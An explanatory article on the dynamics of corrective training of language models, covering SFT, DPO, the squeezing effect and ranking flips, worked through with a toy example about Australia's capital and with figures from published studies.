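# Why a language model's strongest existing error often survives corrective training

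## How training moves probability between right and wrong answers

Corrective training is further training meant to reduce a language model's wrong or unwanted answers, such as false statements, unsafe instructions or flattery. Developers usually judge it by an average, such as the share of test questions the model gets wrong. That average can fall while the model's most probable answer to a given question remains the same wrong one as before. Researchers have found this in several kinds of training, and the causes differ between them. No single study establishes how common it is.

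A *dominant error* is a wrong answer that is also the model's most probable answer to a prompt. It *survives* training if it is still the most probable answer afterwards.

### From scores to answers

A language model, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define it, is a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Strictly speaking the unit is the token, which is a word or a piece of a word. For every token in its vocabulary the model computes a raw score, the logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

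p(k) = exp z(k) / Σ exp z(j)

Here z(k) is the logit of token k, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves them unchanged. The ratio of two probabilities, p(a)/p(b), equals exp(z(a) − z(b)).

Jurafsky and Martin use a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Because its logit is 0.3 higher, "all" is about 1.35 times as probable as "the".

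The model still has to pick a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt always yields the same output, called the greedy answer. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "all" comes up 44% of the time. Most deployed systems sample, because greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive. They usually also set a temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. In the toy vocabulary, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and 0.1 raises it to 0.95, while 10 lowers it to 0.27. The tokens keep the same ranking at every temperature.

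Greedy decoding finds the most probable answer when answers are a single token, but can miss it when they are longer. The probability of a longer answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. Suppose one opening token has probability 0.55 and two possible continuations with probability 0.5 each, while another has probability 0.45 and a continuation with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding chooses the first opening token and produces an answer with probability 0.275, missing the one with probability 0.405.

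### What an average error rate hides

Suppose a model has four possible answers to the question "What is the capital of Australia?", each a single token. In this example, the invented probabilities are 0.60 for Sydney, 0.25 for Canberra, 0.10 for Melbourne and 0.05 for Perth. Canberra is correct, so Sydney is the dominant error. Sampling gives a wrong answer 75% of the time, and greedy decoding gives Sydney every time.

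Now suppose that corrective training brings the sampled error rate down from 75% to 62%. At least three quite different outcomes fit that figure.

| Outcome | Sydney | Canberra (correct) | Melbourne | Perth | Sampled errors | Greedy answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same error stays on top | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 62% | Sydney |
| Another error replaces it | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 62% | Melbourne |
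| The right answer takes over | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 62% | Canberra |

The original error survives only in the first row. In the second row, training has removed it, but greedy decoding is no more accurate. In the third, greedy decoding now gives the right answer every time, but the error rate under sampling is the same in all three rows.

Scoring greedy answers instead of sampled ones separates the third row from the others, but it marks both Sydney and Melbourne simply as wrong. Benchmark accuracy, the percentage of test questions the model answers correctly, combines thousands of prompts that may be in any of these states. Distinguishing the states requires recording the model's top answer to each prompt before and after training.

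### Three kinds of corrective training

Jurafsky and Martin list four stages in the training of current models. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across billions of tokens of text, mostly from the web. The later stages are supervised fine-tuning, preference alignment and reinforcement learning, and developers mostly use these to correct a model.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with responses that somebody has judged good. It raises the probability of each token in those responses. The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, depends only on the probability of the given response, so the method needs no examples of bad answers.

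Preference alignment uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, so the data also cover what the model should not say. The chosen response need not be true. One of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, adapted from a widely used dataset, asks whether ketchup is a smoothie, and the chosen reply includes the false statement that Americans call all bottled foods smoothies. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains on such pairs without building a separate model to score responses. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, gives its loss, which for one pair is:

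L = −log σ( β × [ log( p(chosen) / r(chosen) ) − log( p(rejected) / r(rejected) ) ] )

The probabilities p come from the model in training, and r from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it was before preference training. The function σ maps any number to a value between zero and one, and β sets the scale. The loss falls as the gap between the chosen and rejected answers widens relative to the reference model. It has no term for the model's most probable answer unless that answer is one of the pair.

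In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a reward function scores them, and the update raises the probability of high-reward answers and lowers that of low-reward ones. The reward may come from a second model that predicts human preferences. In mathematics or programming, it can come from an automatic check of the result, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

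The methods also differ in where the training answers come from. On-policy data are responses sampled from the model being trained, and off-policy data come from elsewhere, such as human writers or another model. SFT normally uses off-policy data, as does the common form of DPO, though on-policy versions of DPO exist. The source matters because a model's own samples will often contain its dominant error, while a fixed dataset may not.

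### One step of supervised fine-tuning

SFT is the simplest of these methods to follow in detail. When the correct answer is a single token c, the loss is the cross-entropy, L = −log p(c). Putting the softmax in place of p(c) gives:

L = −z(c) + log Σ exp z(j)

To see how the loss responds to one logit z(k), differentiate each term. The second term gives exp z(k) / Σ exp z(j), which is just p(k). The first gives −1 if k is the correct answer and zero if it is not. So

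∂L/∂z(k) = p(k) − y(k)

where the label y(k) is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for all others. The gradient is probability minus label. Ren derives the same expression by way of the softmax's own derivatives, and treats it as a force that pulls the model's current prediction towards the label. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) starts from the same single-token case. Gradient descent then subtracts the gradient from the logits, multiplied by a step size.

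With a step size of 0.5, the Australian example moves as follows. The gradient and the logit change are those of the first step.

| Answer | Before | Gradient | Change in logit | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.60 | +0.60 | −0.300 | 0.467 | 0.357 |
| Canberra (correct) | 0.25 | −0.75 | +0.375 | 0.382 | 0.503 |
| Melbourne | 0.10 | +0.10 | −0.050 | 0.100 | 0.092 |
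| Perth | 0.05 | +0.05 | −0.025 | 0.051 | 0.048 |

After one step, the probability of the dominant error, Sydney, falls from 0.60 to about 0.47, and the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.25 to about 0.38. The sampled error rate falls from 75% to about 62%, but the greedy answer is still Sydney, and at a temperature of 0.1 the model would give Sydney 88% of the time.

SFT pushes the most probable error down hardest, because the gradient on a wrong token's logit is equal in size to the token's probability (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Weak-Driven Learning*). Sydney's logit fell six times as far as Melbourne's and twelve times as far as Perth's. Perth's probability even rose slightly, from 0.050 to 0.051, because its logit barely moved while Sydney's fell.

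Sydney stayed ahead of Canberra because training stopped too soon. At the start, Sydney's logit was higher by the natural logarithm of 0.60/0.25, about 0.88. One step reduces that lead by the step size times the difference between the two gradients, here 0.5 × 1.35, or 0.675. This left a lead of about 0.20, which the second step more than eliminated. A single step of size 0.65 or larger would also have put Canberra first.

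The correct answer takes longer to overtake a wrong answer that starts with a larger lead. Suppose the model had given Sydney 0.98, Canberra 0.01 and everything else 0.01 together. With the same step size, Canberra overtakes Sydney on the sixth step. After four steps, the sampled error rate has fallen from 99% to 72%, but the greedy answer is still Sydney. So when a training run covers many prompts with the same number of updates each, the prompts on which the model started out most confidently wrong tend to be the last to switch to the correct answer. Practitioners often decide when to stop a run by its performance on held-out examples, as Ren notes. This measure is also an average, so it can level off or satisfy the developers before the correct answer to a particular prompt has overtaken the wrong one.

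### Where a real network departs from the example

The calculation above changes four logits directly. Training a real model changes parameters that all prompts and answers share, so an update on one answer also affects others. Ren shows this with a network that classifies handwritten digits. Training on an image of a 4 also raises the probability of "4" when the input is a 9, but has almost no effect when the input is a 0. The size of the effect depends on how similar the network's gradients are for the two inputs.

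Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, looked for the same spillover in language models. They fine-tuned six small models (410 million to 2.8 billion parameters) on 5,000 prompts with preferred responses. They measured the probability of the preferred response and many others every 25 updates, for 500 of those prompts. The preferred response became more probable throughout training. Rephrasings of it, and the rejected response to the same prompt, which was not used in training, became slightly more probable at first and less probable only later. Random strings of words became less probable from the start.

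Their explanation is that two effects compete. The update raises the probability of responses that resemble the correct one, but it also pushes all other responses down because probabilities must sum to one. The first effect is stronger early on, when the gradient is large. As the correct response approaches its target, the gradient shrinks and the second effect becomes stronger. If a dominant error closely resembles the correct answer, the first effect would slow its decline, and the correct answer could overtake it later than the four-answer arithmetic predicts. The measurements are averages over 500 prompts, so they do not show how often an individual error stayed in first place for this reason.

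The probability of one group of wrong responses did not come back down. When Ren and Sutherland paired a prompt with the preferred response to a *different* training prompt, the probability of that mismatched response kept rising, though more slowly than that of the right one. This happens partly because the model is also learning the mismatched response directly, as the answer to its own prompt. They offer this as a hypothesis about why SFT can encourage some hallucinations, which are confident false statements. SFT could also make a new error the most probable answer in this way, which is the second outcome in the table of cities.

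For longer responses, training differs from use. During SFT, the model predicts each token from the correct tokens before it, even if it would have generated different ones. Jurafsky and Martin call this teacher forcing. In use, the model predicts each token from those it has already generated. If the dominant error and the correct answer differ in their first token, the model's choice of that token determines which answer it continues. Large increases in the probability of later correct tokens therefore don't change the greedy answer until the correct first token becomes more probable than the wrong one.

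Training also has a weakness when a wrong token is unlikely, because the push on the token equals its probability. Chen and colleagues argue that this leaves hard examples under-learned. During training, they add the logits of an earlier, weaker checkpoint of the model to the current ones, which restores some probability to the old mistakes and therefore some of the push against them. On models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, this improved average scores over plain SFT by up to 5.9 points in mathematics and 4.4 in code. These accuracy gains don't establish whether the newly correct answers replaced errors that had survived the first round of SFT.

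The discussion so far concerns training that raises the probability of a correct answer and lowers that of wrong answers as a result. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) contrasts this implicit suppression with reinforcement learning, which often penalises wrong outputs explicitly. DPO also explicitly penalises the rejected response. An update that lowers the probability of a particular output is called a negative gradient. If that output was already unlikely, most of the probability it loses can move to the answer that was already most likely, which Ren and Sutherland call the squeezing effect. When the most likely answer is wrong, further training of this kind can strengthen the error instead of helping the correct answer overtake it.

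## Penalising an unlikely answer can strengthen the most likely one

Suppose a trainer applies a negative gradient to Perth, the least likely answer in the Australian example. This is the SFT update with its sign reversed, so it adds probability minus label to each logit instead of subtracting it. With a step size of 1, Perth's logit changes by 0.05 − 1, or −0.95, and every other logit rises by that answer's probability.

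| Answer | Before | Change in logit (first step) | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.60 | +0.60 | 0.708 | 0.810 |
| Canberra (correct) | 0.25 | +0.25 | 0.208 | 0.144 |
| Melbourne | 0.10 | +0.10 | 0.072 | 0.043 |
| Perth (penalised) | 0.05 | −0.95 | 0.013 | 0.003 |

Perth's probability falls to about 0.01, as the trainer intended. But Sydney's rises from 0.60 to about 0.71, while Canberra's falls from 0.25 to about 0.21. As a result, the share of sampled answers that are wrong rises from 75% to 79%. Sydney gains nearly three times as much probability as Perth loses, and the rest comes from Canberra and Melbourne. A second step lowers Perth's probability by only another 0.01 but raises Sydney's by another 0.10.

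The other logits rise because the softmax calculates Perth's probability by dividing the exponential of its logit by the sum of all four exponentials. The update lowers this probability both by reducing Perth's exponential and by increasing the other three. Sydney makes up 60% of the sum, so raising its logit lowers Perth's probability more than raising Canberra's or Melbourne's would, whether or not Sydney is correct.

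A negative gradient also keeps pushing hard on an answer that is already very unlikely. The size of its push on the penalised logit is one minus the answer's probability, so it is close to its maximum when that probability is near zero. In SFT, by contrast, the push on a wrong answer shrinks as the answer becomes less likely.

### Which answers gain

Let d(i) be the change in the logit of answer i. Its new probability is the old one multiplied by exp d(i) and divided by

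Z = Σ p(j) exp d(j)

This Z is the average of all the multipliers, weighted by the old probabilities. An answer therefore gains if its own multiplier is above the average. In the example Z is about 1.54, so an answer gains only if it started with a probability above ln 1.54, or about 0.43. Only Sydney did. For small steps, the condition for answer i to gain from a penalty on answer k simplifies to

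p(i) > Σ p(j)² − p(k)

With Perth as answer k, the right-hand side is 0.435 − 0.05, or 0.385.

The penalised answer always loses probability, because its logit is the only one that falls. The most probable of the remaining answers always gains probability, because its logit rises the most. If several answers tie for that place, they all gain. Both results hold for every step size and every starting distribution. Ren and Sutherland prove them in an appendix for a logistic-regression classifier, which computes its logits by multiplying a fixed vector of features by trainable weights. Their proof compares each answer's probability before and after the step, and the effective step size is the learning rate times the squared length of the feature vector.

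How the other answers change depends on the distribution, and Ren and Sutherland describe trends rather than guarantees. Likely answers tend to gain probability and unlikely ones to lose it. The effect is stronger when a few answers hold most of the probability, and stronger still when the penalised answer was already improbable. The small-step condition explains both. A concentrated distribution has a large sum of squares, and a small p(k) subtracts little from it, so in both cases an answer needs a higher probability to gain.

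They illustrated this with a simulated 50-class classifier. When every class had a probability of about 0.02, penalising one of them spread its probability evenly over the rest. They then used a distribution in which seven classes held most of the probability. Penalising the most likely class moved probability to other likely ones and left the unlikely ones almost unchanged. Penalising a class with a probability of about 0.00001 instead sharply raised the probability of the most likely class and lowered all the others, including some that had been fairly likely.

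A negative gradient can help or harm, depending on which answer it penalises. If the trainer penalises Sydney instead of Perth, with the same step size, the probabilities become 0.45 for Sydney, 0.36 for Canberra, 0.12 for Melbourne and 0.06 for Perth. The sampled error rate falls from 75% to 64%, and a second step makes Canberra the most likely answer, at 0.53. When the most probable answer is wrong, penalising it with a small enough step raises the probability of the correct answer, whatever its rank. This is because the sum of the squared probabilities can never exceed the largest probability, so when answer k is the most probable one, the right-hand side of the condition is zero or negative and every other answer gains probability.

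However, the second most likely answer gains the most, which is why Canberra became the most likely. If Melbourne had started with 0.25 and Canberra with 0.10, the same two steps would have made Melbourne the new dominant error.

### From four logits to a whole network

In a real model, training can't adjust each logit separately. Ren and Sutherland therefore write the effect of one training step on the model's answers to another prompt as the product of three factors.

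One factor is the residual, which is the model's probability for each answer minus that answer's label, calculated on the training example. It sets the direction and strength of the push. In the Perth example, the residual is the list of numbers in the table's third column.

The penalty's effect on other prompts also depends on the kernel, the gradient similarity between the trained prompt and the observed one, which determines how much of the effect carries over. A penalty on "Perth" as the answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" would probably carry over almost fully to "Which city is Australia's capital?" and hardly at all to a question about boiling water.

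The remaining factor depends on the model's current probabilities for the observed prompt. It turns changes in logits into changes in log-probability:

change in log p(i) = d(i) − Σ p(j) d(j)

An answer becomes more likely when its logit change exceeds the average change across all answers, weighted by their current probabilities. This is the small-step version of the comparison with Z above, and squeezing arises from it.

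The formula is an approximation for small steps. To apply it over a whole training run, Ren and Sutherland also assume that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable. They checked this directly in a network that classifies handwritten digits. For language models the full kernel is too large to compute, so they tracked a lower bound on its size, and that was fairly stable too.

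When a response has more than one token, the model predicts each token from its context, which is the prompt plus the response tokens so far. Two responses to the same prompt share a context only until their first differing token, and DPO's effect depends on this.

### Why the effect cancels in the simplest version of DPO

The squeezing proof concerns a penalty on its own. DPO always pairs a penalty on the rejected response with a push in favour of the chosen one. Each push has the form of the SFT residual, multiplied by a common factor:

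β × (1 − a) × (p − y)

Here β is the scale from the DPO loss, and a is a number between zero and one that grows as the model separates the pair better than the reference model does. DPO subtracts the rejected response's residual from the chosen one's. If both answers are single tokens in the same context, the probabilities p are identical in the two residuals and cancel:

(p − y(chosen)) − (p − y(rejected)) = y(rejected) − y(chosen)

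If the model could also adjust each logit freely, the chosen answer's logit would rise, the rejected answer's would fall by the same amount, and no other logit would move.

If Canberra is the chosen answer and Perth the rejected one, a combined step that moves their logits by +1 and −1 raises Canberra from 0.25 to 0.49 and lowers Sydney from 0.60 to 0.43. Sydney, the dominant error, loses first place even though it is not in the pair, only because Canberra takes a larger share. The same penalty on Perth strengthened Sydney when applied alone, but Sydney does not gain in the combined step.

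The cancellation also means that DPO never pushes directly on a dominant error outside the pair. If the trainer prefers Melbourne to Perth, Sydney remains 2.4 times as probable as Canberra however long training continues. Sydney's probability can even rise slightly if the rejected answer is sufficiently more probable than the chosen one, because the pair's combined probability then falls.

In this simple setting, the chosen answer's own probability cannot fall. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) derives the condition for such a fall in a general network, using the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities with respect to the parameters. The chosen response becomes less probable when the inner product of the two gradients exceeds the squared length of the chosen response's gradient. With one shared context and free logits, the squared length minus the inner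 product equals 1 − p(chosen) + p(rejected), which is always positive. If the chosen response does become less probable during DPO, some feature of real networks must therefore be responsible.

One such feature is that the chosen and rejected responses can diverge before the answer. Suppose the chosen response is "The capital is Canberra" and the rejected one is "It is Perth". DPO penalises "Perth" after "It is" but raises "Canberra" after "The capital is", so the penalty isn't paired with an increase in the same context. If "Sydney" is the most likely continuation after "It is", the penalty strengthens it, just as in the first table. Raising "Canberra" after "The capital is" offsets this squeezing only to the extent that the two contexts are similar under the kernel.

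The kernel also complicates updates within a single context, because a network computes all its logits from shared internal features. Raising the logit of "Canberra" can therefore also move the logits of related tokens, possibly including "Sydney". Noam Razin and colleagues use this geometry of the model's embeddings to give a rival explanation of why chosen responses become less likely. Ren and Sutherland accept that the two pushes cancel when the contexts are identical, but argue that squeezing dominates when the contexts are dissimilar. They leave the interaction of the two pushes to future work, so their proof doesn't extend to DPO as a whole, and the case for squeezing in DPO rests on experiments.

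### What happened to real models

Ren and Sutherland repeated their SFT experiment with DPO on small models from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families, again with 5,000 training examples and 500 tracked prompts. The examples came from two public preference datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. These data were off-policy, so the model being trained was often unlikely to produce the rejected response.

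DPO kept widening the gap between preferred and rejected responses, as its loss is designed to do, but both ended up less probable than before. The probability of the preferred response typically rose a little at first and then fell, always more slowly than that of the rejected one. Rephrasings of both responses and unrelated English sentences also became less probable.

If every response Ren and Sutherland tracked was losing probability, some other output had to be gaining it. To find it, they summed the log-probabilities of the model's most likely token at each position in the response. This sum, which they describe as the log-probability of the greedy response, rose from −113 to −63 over 8 epochs (passes through the training data). During SFT, the log-probability of the preferred response had risen more slowly, from −130 to −90.

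The name "greedy response" is slightly misleading, because the model did not generate this text freely. At each position, Ren and Sutherland gave the model the preferred response up to that point, recorded the probability of the most likely next token, and then continued with the preferred response's token. The rise shows that the model's next-token predictions became much more concentrated when it was following text somebody else had written. It doesn't establish that the top tokens were wrong, or that they stayed the same from one epoch to the next. Either a strengthening dominant error or growing certainty about acceptable wording would produce such a rise.

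Ren and Sutherland also compared runs with 0, 1 and 10 epochs of SFT before DPO, all using the same learning rate. The longer the SFT, the faster the tracked responses lost probability once DPO began. This is what squeezing should produce, since more SFT concentrates the model's predictions and makes the rejected response less likely, and both should make squeezing worse. The experiment can't separate these two causes.

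Ren acknowledges in the thesis that these experiments stop at models of about 3 billion parameters. Mouiche and Bahi repeated the measurement on four models of up to 7 billion parameters. With Pythia-410M and Anthropic-HH, DPO lowered the log-probability of chosen responses by 11.90 and of rejected responses by 26.35, while raising that of the model's top tokens by 5.85. A drop of 11.90 makes a whole response roughly 150,000 times less probable, although the drop per token is much smaller.

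Ordinary DPO doesn't always make the chosen response less probable. On UltraFeedback, LLaMA-7B's chosen responses became more probable, by 1.13. On Anthropic-HH, chosen responses fell by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B but by 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B. The two models are the same size, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

DPO has some built-in protection. As the model separates a pair more clearly, a approaches one and the factor β(1 − a) shrinks, which weakens both pushes. On Pythia-410M, however, Mouiche and Bahi found that this factor fell by only 43.5% on average over the first 4,500 training examples. More than half of the initial push remained, although many rejected responses had become very improbable. The factor also depends on how far the model has separated the pair since the start of DPO, so a rejected response that was already improbable in the reference model still receives the full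 penalty at first.

### Training on the rejected responses first

Ren and Sutherland's remedy was to run SFT on the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones before starting DPO. The extra training makes the rejected responses likely, so the later penalty falls on high-probability answers, where it does less harm. In the Australian example, this means raising Perth's probability before penalising it.

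They tested the method on Qwen1.5-1.8B, with two epochs of SFT followed by up to six of DPO. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku then compared the trained model's answers on 1,000 test questions against those of a model trained in the usual sequence. The table gives the share of comparisons that the new method won.

| Epochs of DPO | Judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo | Judged by Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
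| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Before DPO the new method was slightly worse, as expected for a model that had just been trained on the less preferred answers. After DPO it was ahead at every point, though the judges disagreed about by how much. The log-probability of the top tokens dropped when DPO began and ended well below that of the usual method, which is consistent with the new method working by reducing squeezing. But a win rate measures the general quality of answers, and a model can win more comparisons while the same wrong answer remains its most likely one for particular prompts. The studies of the other remedies below have the same limitation, because they report win rates, average log-probabilities and benchmark scores but don't count how many dominant errors survived.

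Mouiche and Bahi got a less encouraging result when they tried the same remedy on Pythia-410M. The log-probability of chosen responses still fell by 12.20, slightly more than with ordinary DPO. For unrelated responses it fell by 20.27 instead of 27.55, so the remedy reduced some of the wider damage. The two studies used different models and different measures of success, and neither shows how well the remedy would work elsewhere.

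### Taking rejected answers from the model itself

Training on on-policy data is another way to keep the penalty away from unlikely answers, because most of a model's own samples are answers it gives a fairly high probability. In the Australian example, 60% of samples would be Sydney, and penalising Sydney raises the probability of Canberra.

Ren and Sutherland support this idea with their simulated classifier and with other researchers' findings that on-policy versions of DPO often outperform off-policy ones. They did not measure squeezing in on-policy training of a language model, because the training responses change each round, which makes them hard to compare with a fixed set of test responses. They also suspect that on-policy data help for other reasons, so better results alone would not confirm the explanation.

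The method also needs the correct answer to appear among the samples. If Canberra had a probability of 0.01, about 98% of sampled pairs would not contain it, so a trainer would mostly be choosing between wrong answers. Reinforcement learning has a similar problem, and because it also penalises outputs, it can cause squeezing too.

### Weakening the penalty once an answer is unlikely

A more direct approach is to stop pushing when there is little left to push down. Mouiche and Bahi multiply the rejected response's term in the DPO loss by a gate, a number between zero and one:

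g = σ( α × (s − τ) )

s is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives the tokens of the rejected response. With the default settings of τ = 0.10 and α = 50, the gate is 0.99 when s is 0.20, 0.5 when s is 0.10, and 0.08 when s is 0.05. It never falls below about 0.007, so some of the penalty always remains. The method recomputes the gate for every pair as training proceeds, so two examples in the same batch can receive very different penalties.

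The table shows what happened on Pythia-410M with Anthropic-HH. All figures are changes in log-probability from the start of preference training.

| Method | Chosen responses | Rejected responses | Unrelated responses | Gap between chosen and rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | −11.90 | −26.35 | −27.55 | +14.45 |
| Gated DPO | +1.17 | −7.31 | −1.42 | +8.48 |

The gated model creates a smaller gap between the chosen and rejected responses, but it does this by making the chosen response slightly more probable, and unrelated responses lose far less probability. Chosen responses gained probability in all eight combinations of model and dataset that Mouiche and Bahi tried.

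Reduced squeezing explains only part of the chosen response's gains. When the gate is low, the gap counts for less in the loss, so the factor that scales both pushes shrinks more slowly. It fell by 24.8% instead of 43.5% over the same period, so the push in favour of the chosen response lasted longer.

Existing variants of DPO gave some of the same benefit without a gate. IPO trains toward a fixed gap between chosen and rejected responses instead of an ever wider one, and chosen responses lost only 0.95 with it. Cal-DPO sets a separate target for each response, and chosen responses gained 1.03. Both results suggest much of the damage comes from continuing to widen a gap that is already wide enough.

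The evidence that gating improves the answers themselves is weak. Mouiche and Bahi compared gated and ungated models on 30 held-out prompts, with GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 as judges. The gated versions won between 52.0% and 68.7% of comparisons, depending on the model, method and judge. With so few prompts, the lowest win rates are hard to distinguish from a tie.

A very similar idea had already appeared in work on vision-language models, which answer questions about images or describe them. In *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) multiply the rejected response's term by a "cooling weight", which falls as the average log-probability of that response's tokens falls. Before this, they add a stage of SFT that discourages overconfidence. Their main experiments used Qwen2.5-VL with 72 billion parameters, the largest model in which any of these researchers looked for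 squeezing.

They trained on 10,000 simple image captions and examined the model's predictions for 1,000 others. After ordinary DPO, the top token often had a probability above 80%. With the cooling weight, it stayed at about 50 to 60%. Ordinary DPO also raised the calibration error, the average mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy, from 0.12 to 0.25, while the cooled version kept it between 0.08 and 0.10. Confidence under ordinary DPO grew well beyond what accuracy justified, so better knowledge does not fully explain the higher top probabilities. The Pythia measurements lack this comparison with accuracy.

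On CIDEr, a standard measure of caption quality, the full method scored 142.6 and ordinary DPO scored 137.2. In other tests by Zhang and colleagues, replacing the cooling weight with a constant lowered the score by only 1.1 points, while removing the preliminary stage lowered it by 5.0. How concentrated the model's predictions are before preference training seems to matter at least as much as how the penalty is applied, which agrees with Ren and Sutherland's finding about longer SFT.

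### Changing how the update is computed

The remedies so far change the data or the loss. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the optimiser, the procedure that turns the loss into parameter updates. Sharpness-aware minimisation, an existing technique, first moves the parameters a small distance in the direction that increases the loss fastest. It then computes the gradient at that point and uses it to update the original parameters. The technique is usually used to steer training away from solutions where a small change in the parameters would greatly increase the loss.

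Their explanation of why this should help concerns curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the logits move. They study the same kind of classifier as Ren and Sutherland and follow the residual, probability minus label, along separate directions in the space of logits. Each direction has its own curvature λ. To a first approximation, one step of ordinary training multiplies the residual in that direction by

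1 − step × λ

In SFT the step is positive, so the residual shrinks, fastest where curvature is highest. A negative gradient reverses the sign of the step, so the residual grows, again fastest where curvature is highest. Luo and colleagues identify this growth as the source of squeezing. Sharpness-aware minimisation adds a term proportional to λ², which can slow the growth most where curvature is highest.

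In the classifier, a penalty needs an initial displacement in the opposite direction from the usual one, and the usual direction makes squeezing worse. Luo and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with three classes. They trained the classifier to answer class 0 and then penalised class 1. Class 0 gained probability while both other classes lost it, and only the reversed displacement reduced the effect. Standard DPO software already gives the rejected response a minus sign in the loss, which reverses the displacement, so a single positive setting works for both responses.

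Applying the technique to a whole model nearly doubles the computation. Luo and colleagues apply it only to the final layer, which computes the logits, and this adds about 2 to 3% to training time. They tracked the most confident response in GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B during DPO. The technique kept that response from gaining probability, made the chosen response more likely, and slowed the fall in the rejected response's probability.

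The improvement in answers was modest and depended on careful tuning. On Pythia-2.8B, with GPT-5 mini as the judge, the share of comparisons won against the model before DPO rose from 70.5% to 72.3% for dialogue and from 84.2% to 89.6% for summaries. These figures are for the best displacement size. With a displacement ten times smaller or larger, the dialogue model did slightly worse than ordinary DPO by the same measure.

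Luo and colleagues also tested the technique on harmful requests, this time using Gemma-2B-IT and on-policy data, meaning that both responses in each pair were sampled from the model itself. Ordinary DPO lowered the share of requests that the model refused from 80.5% to 77.0% on the training prompts and from 72.3% to 70.8% on the test prompts. With the modified optimiser, the shares were 81.4% and 75.4%. The test percentages all match whole numbers out of 65. If the test set had 65 prompts, the model refused one fewer than it originally had after ordinary DPO, and two more after the modified version. The drop on the training prompts is larger, and it suggests that on-policy data does not reliably prevent preference training from moving probability in the wrong direction.

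## Preference pairs the model already ranks wrongly

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, found that when a model initially gives the rejected response more probability than the chosen one, DPO rarely reverses that order. Such a reversal is called a *ranking flip*. Flips are rare even though DPO's loss compares the rejected response, which may be the dominant error itself, directly with a better answer.

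### How many rankings flipped

The measure is ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Reward accuracy is more lenient. It counts a pair as correct if the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's is higher than it was under the reference model, even if the rejected response is still more probable.

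Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, first with SFT and then with DPO, using three random seeds for each model. For each of 1,000 training pairs, they recorded whether the model ranked it correctly before DPO and at later points. The original models ranked only 46% to 47% of the training pairs correctly, and SFT on chosen responses barely changes ranking accuracy.

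During DPO the loss fell steadily, but mostly because the model widened the gap in pairs it already ranked correctly. In the Pythia run that the paper describes in most detail, fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs had flipped by the time the validation loss reached its lowest point, where a developer would normally stop. A few pairs that the model had initially ranked correctly had become misranked. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

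Ranking accuracy also barely changed in publicly released models. On AlpacaFarm, a dataset in which several people judged each pair, Tulu 2 7B ranked 41.9% of pairs correctly before DPO and 42.1% afterwards. Zephyr 7B went from 41.5% to 42.1%. Some pairs could have become correct while a similar number became wrong, leaving the totals almost unchanged. The training runs are better evidence because the researchers followed individual pairs, but those runs used only one dataset and no model larger than 7 billion parameters.

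### Why the loss can fall without a flip

Let c be the reference model's lead for the wrong response, meaning the log-probability of the rejected response minus that of the chosen one. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a lead of one nat makes a response about 2.7 times as probable. The DPO loss for the pair can then take this form:

L = −log σ( β × [ log( p(chosen) / p(rejected) ) + c ] )

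At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference model, so the log-ratio is −c and the bracket is zero. The loss is therefore log 2, about 0.69, however wrong the ranking is. When the two responses become equally probable, the log-ratio is zero and the loss is −log σ(βc). Chen and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.1 that the model ranks the pair correctly if and only if the loss is at most −log σ(βc).

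The table gives the threshold for β = 0.1, a common setting. The last column shows how much of the initial push on the pair remains when the model ranks the two responses equally. This is the factor 1 − a from the previous section, relative to its starting value.

| Lead of the wrong response in the reference model | Loss needed for a flip | Push remaining at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 nats | 0.60 | 90% |
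| 20 nats | 0.13 | 24% |
| 50 nats | 0.007 | 1.3% |

If the rejected response leads by 2 nats, a small improvement in the loss is enough to reverse the ranking. A lead of 50 nats is reversed only once the loss has fallen to about a hundredth of its starting value, and by then training is pushing the two responses apart with almost no force. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this *premature satisfaction* in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*. The push weakens because the model has improved on the reference model, even though it still ranks the pair wrongly.

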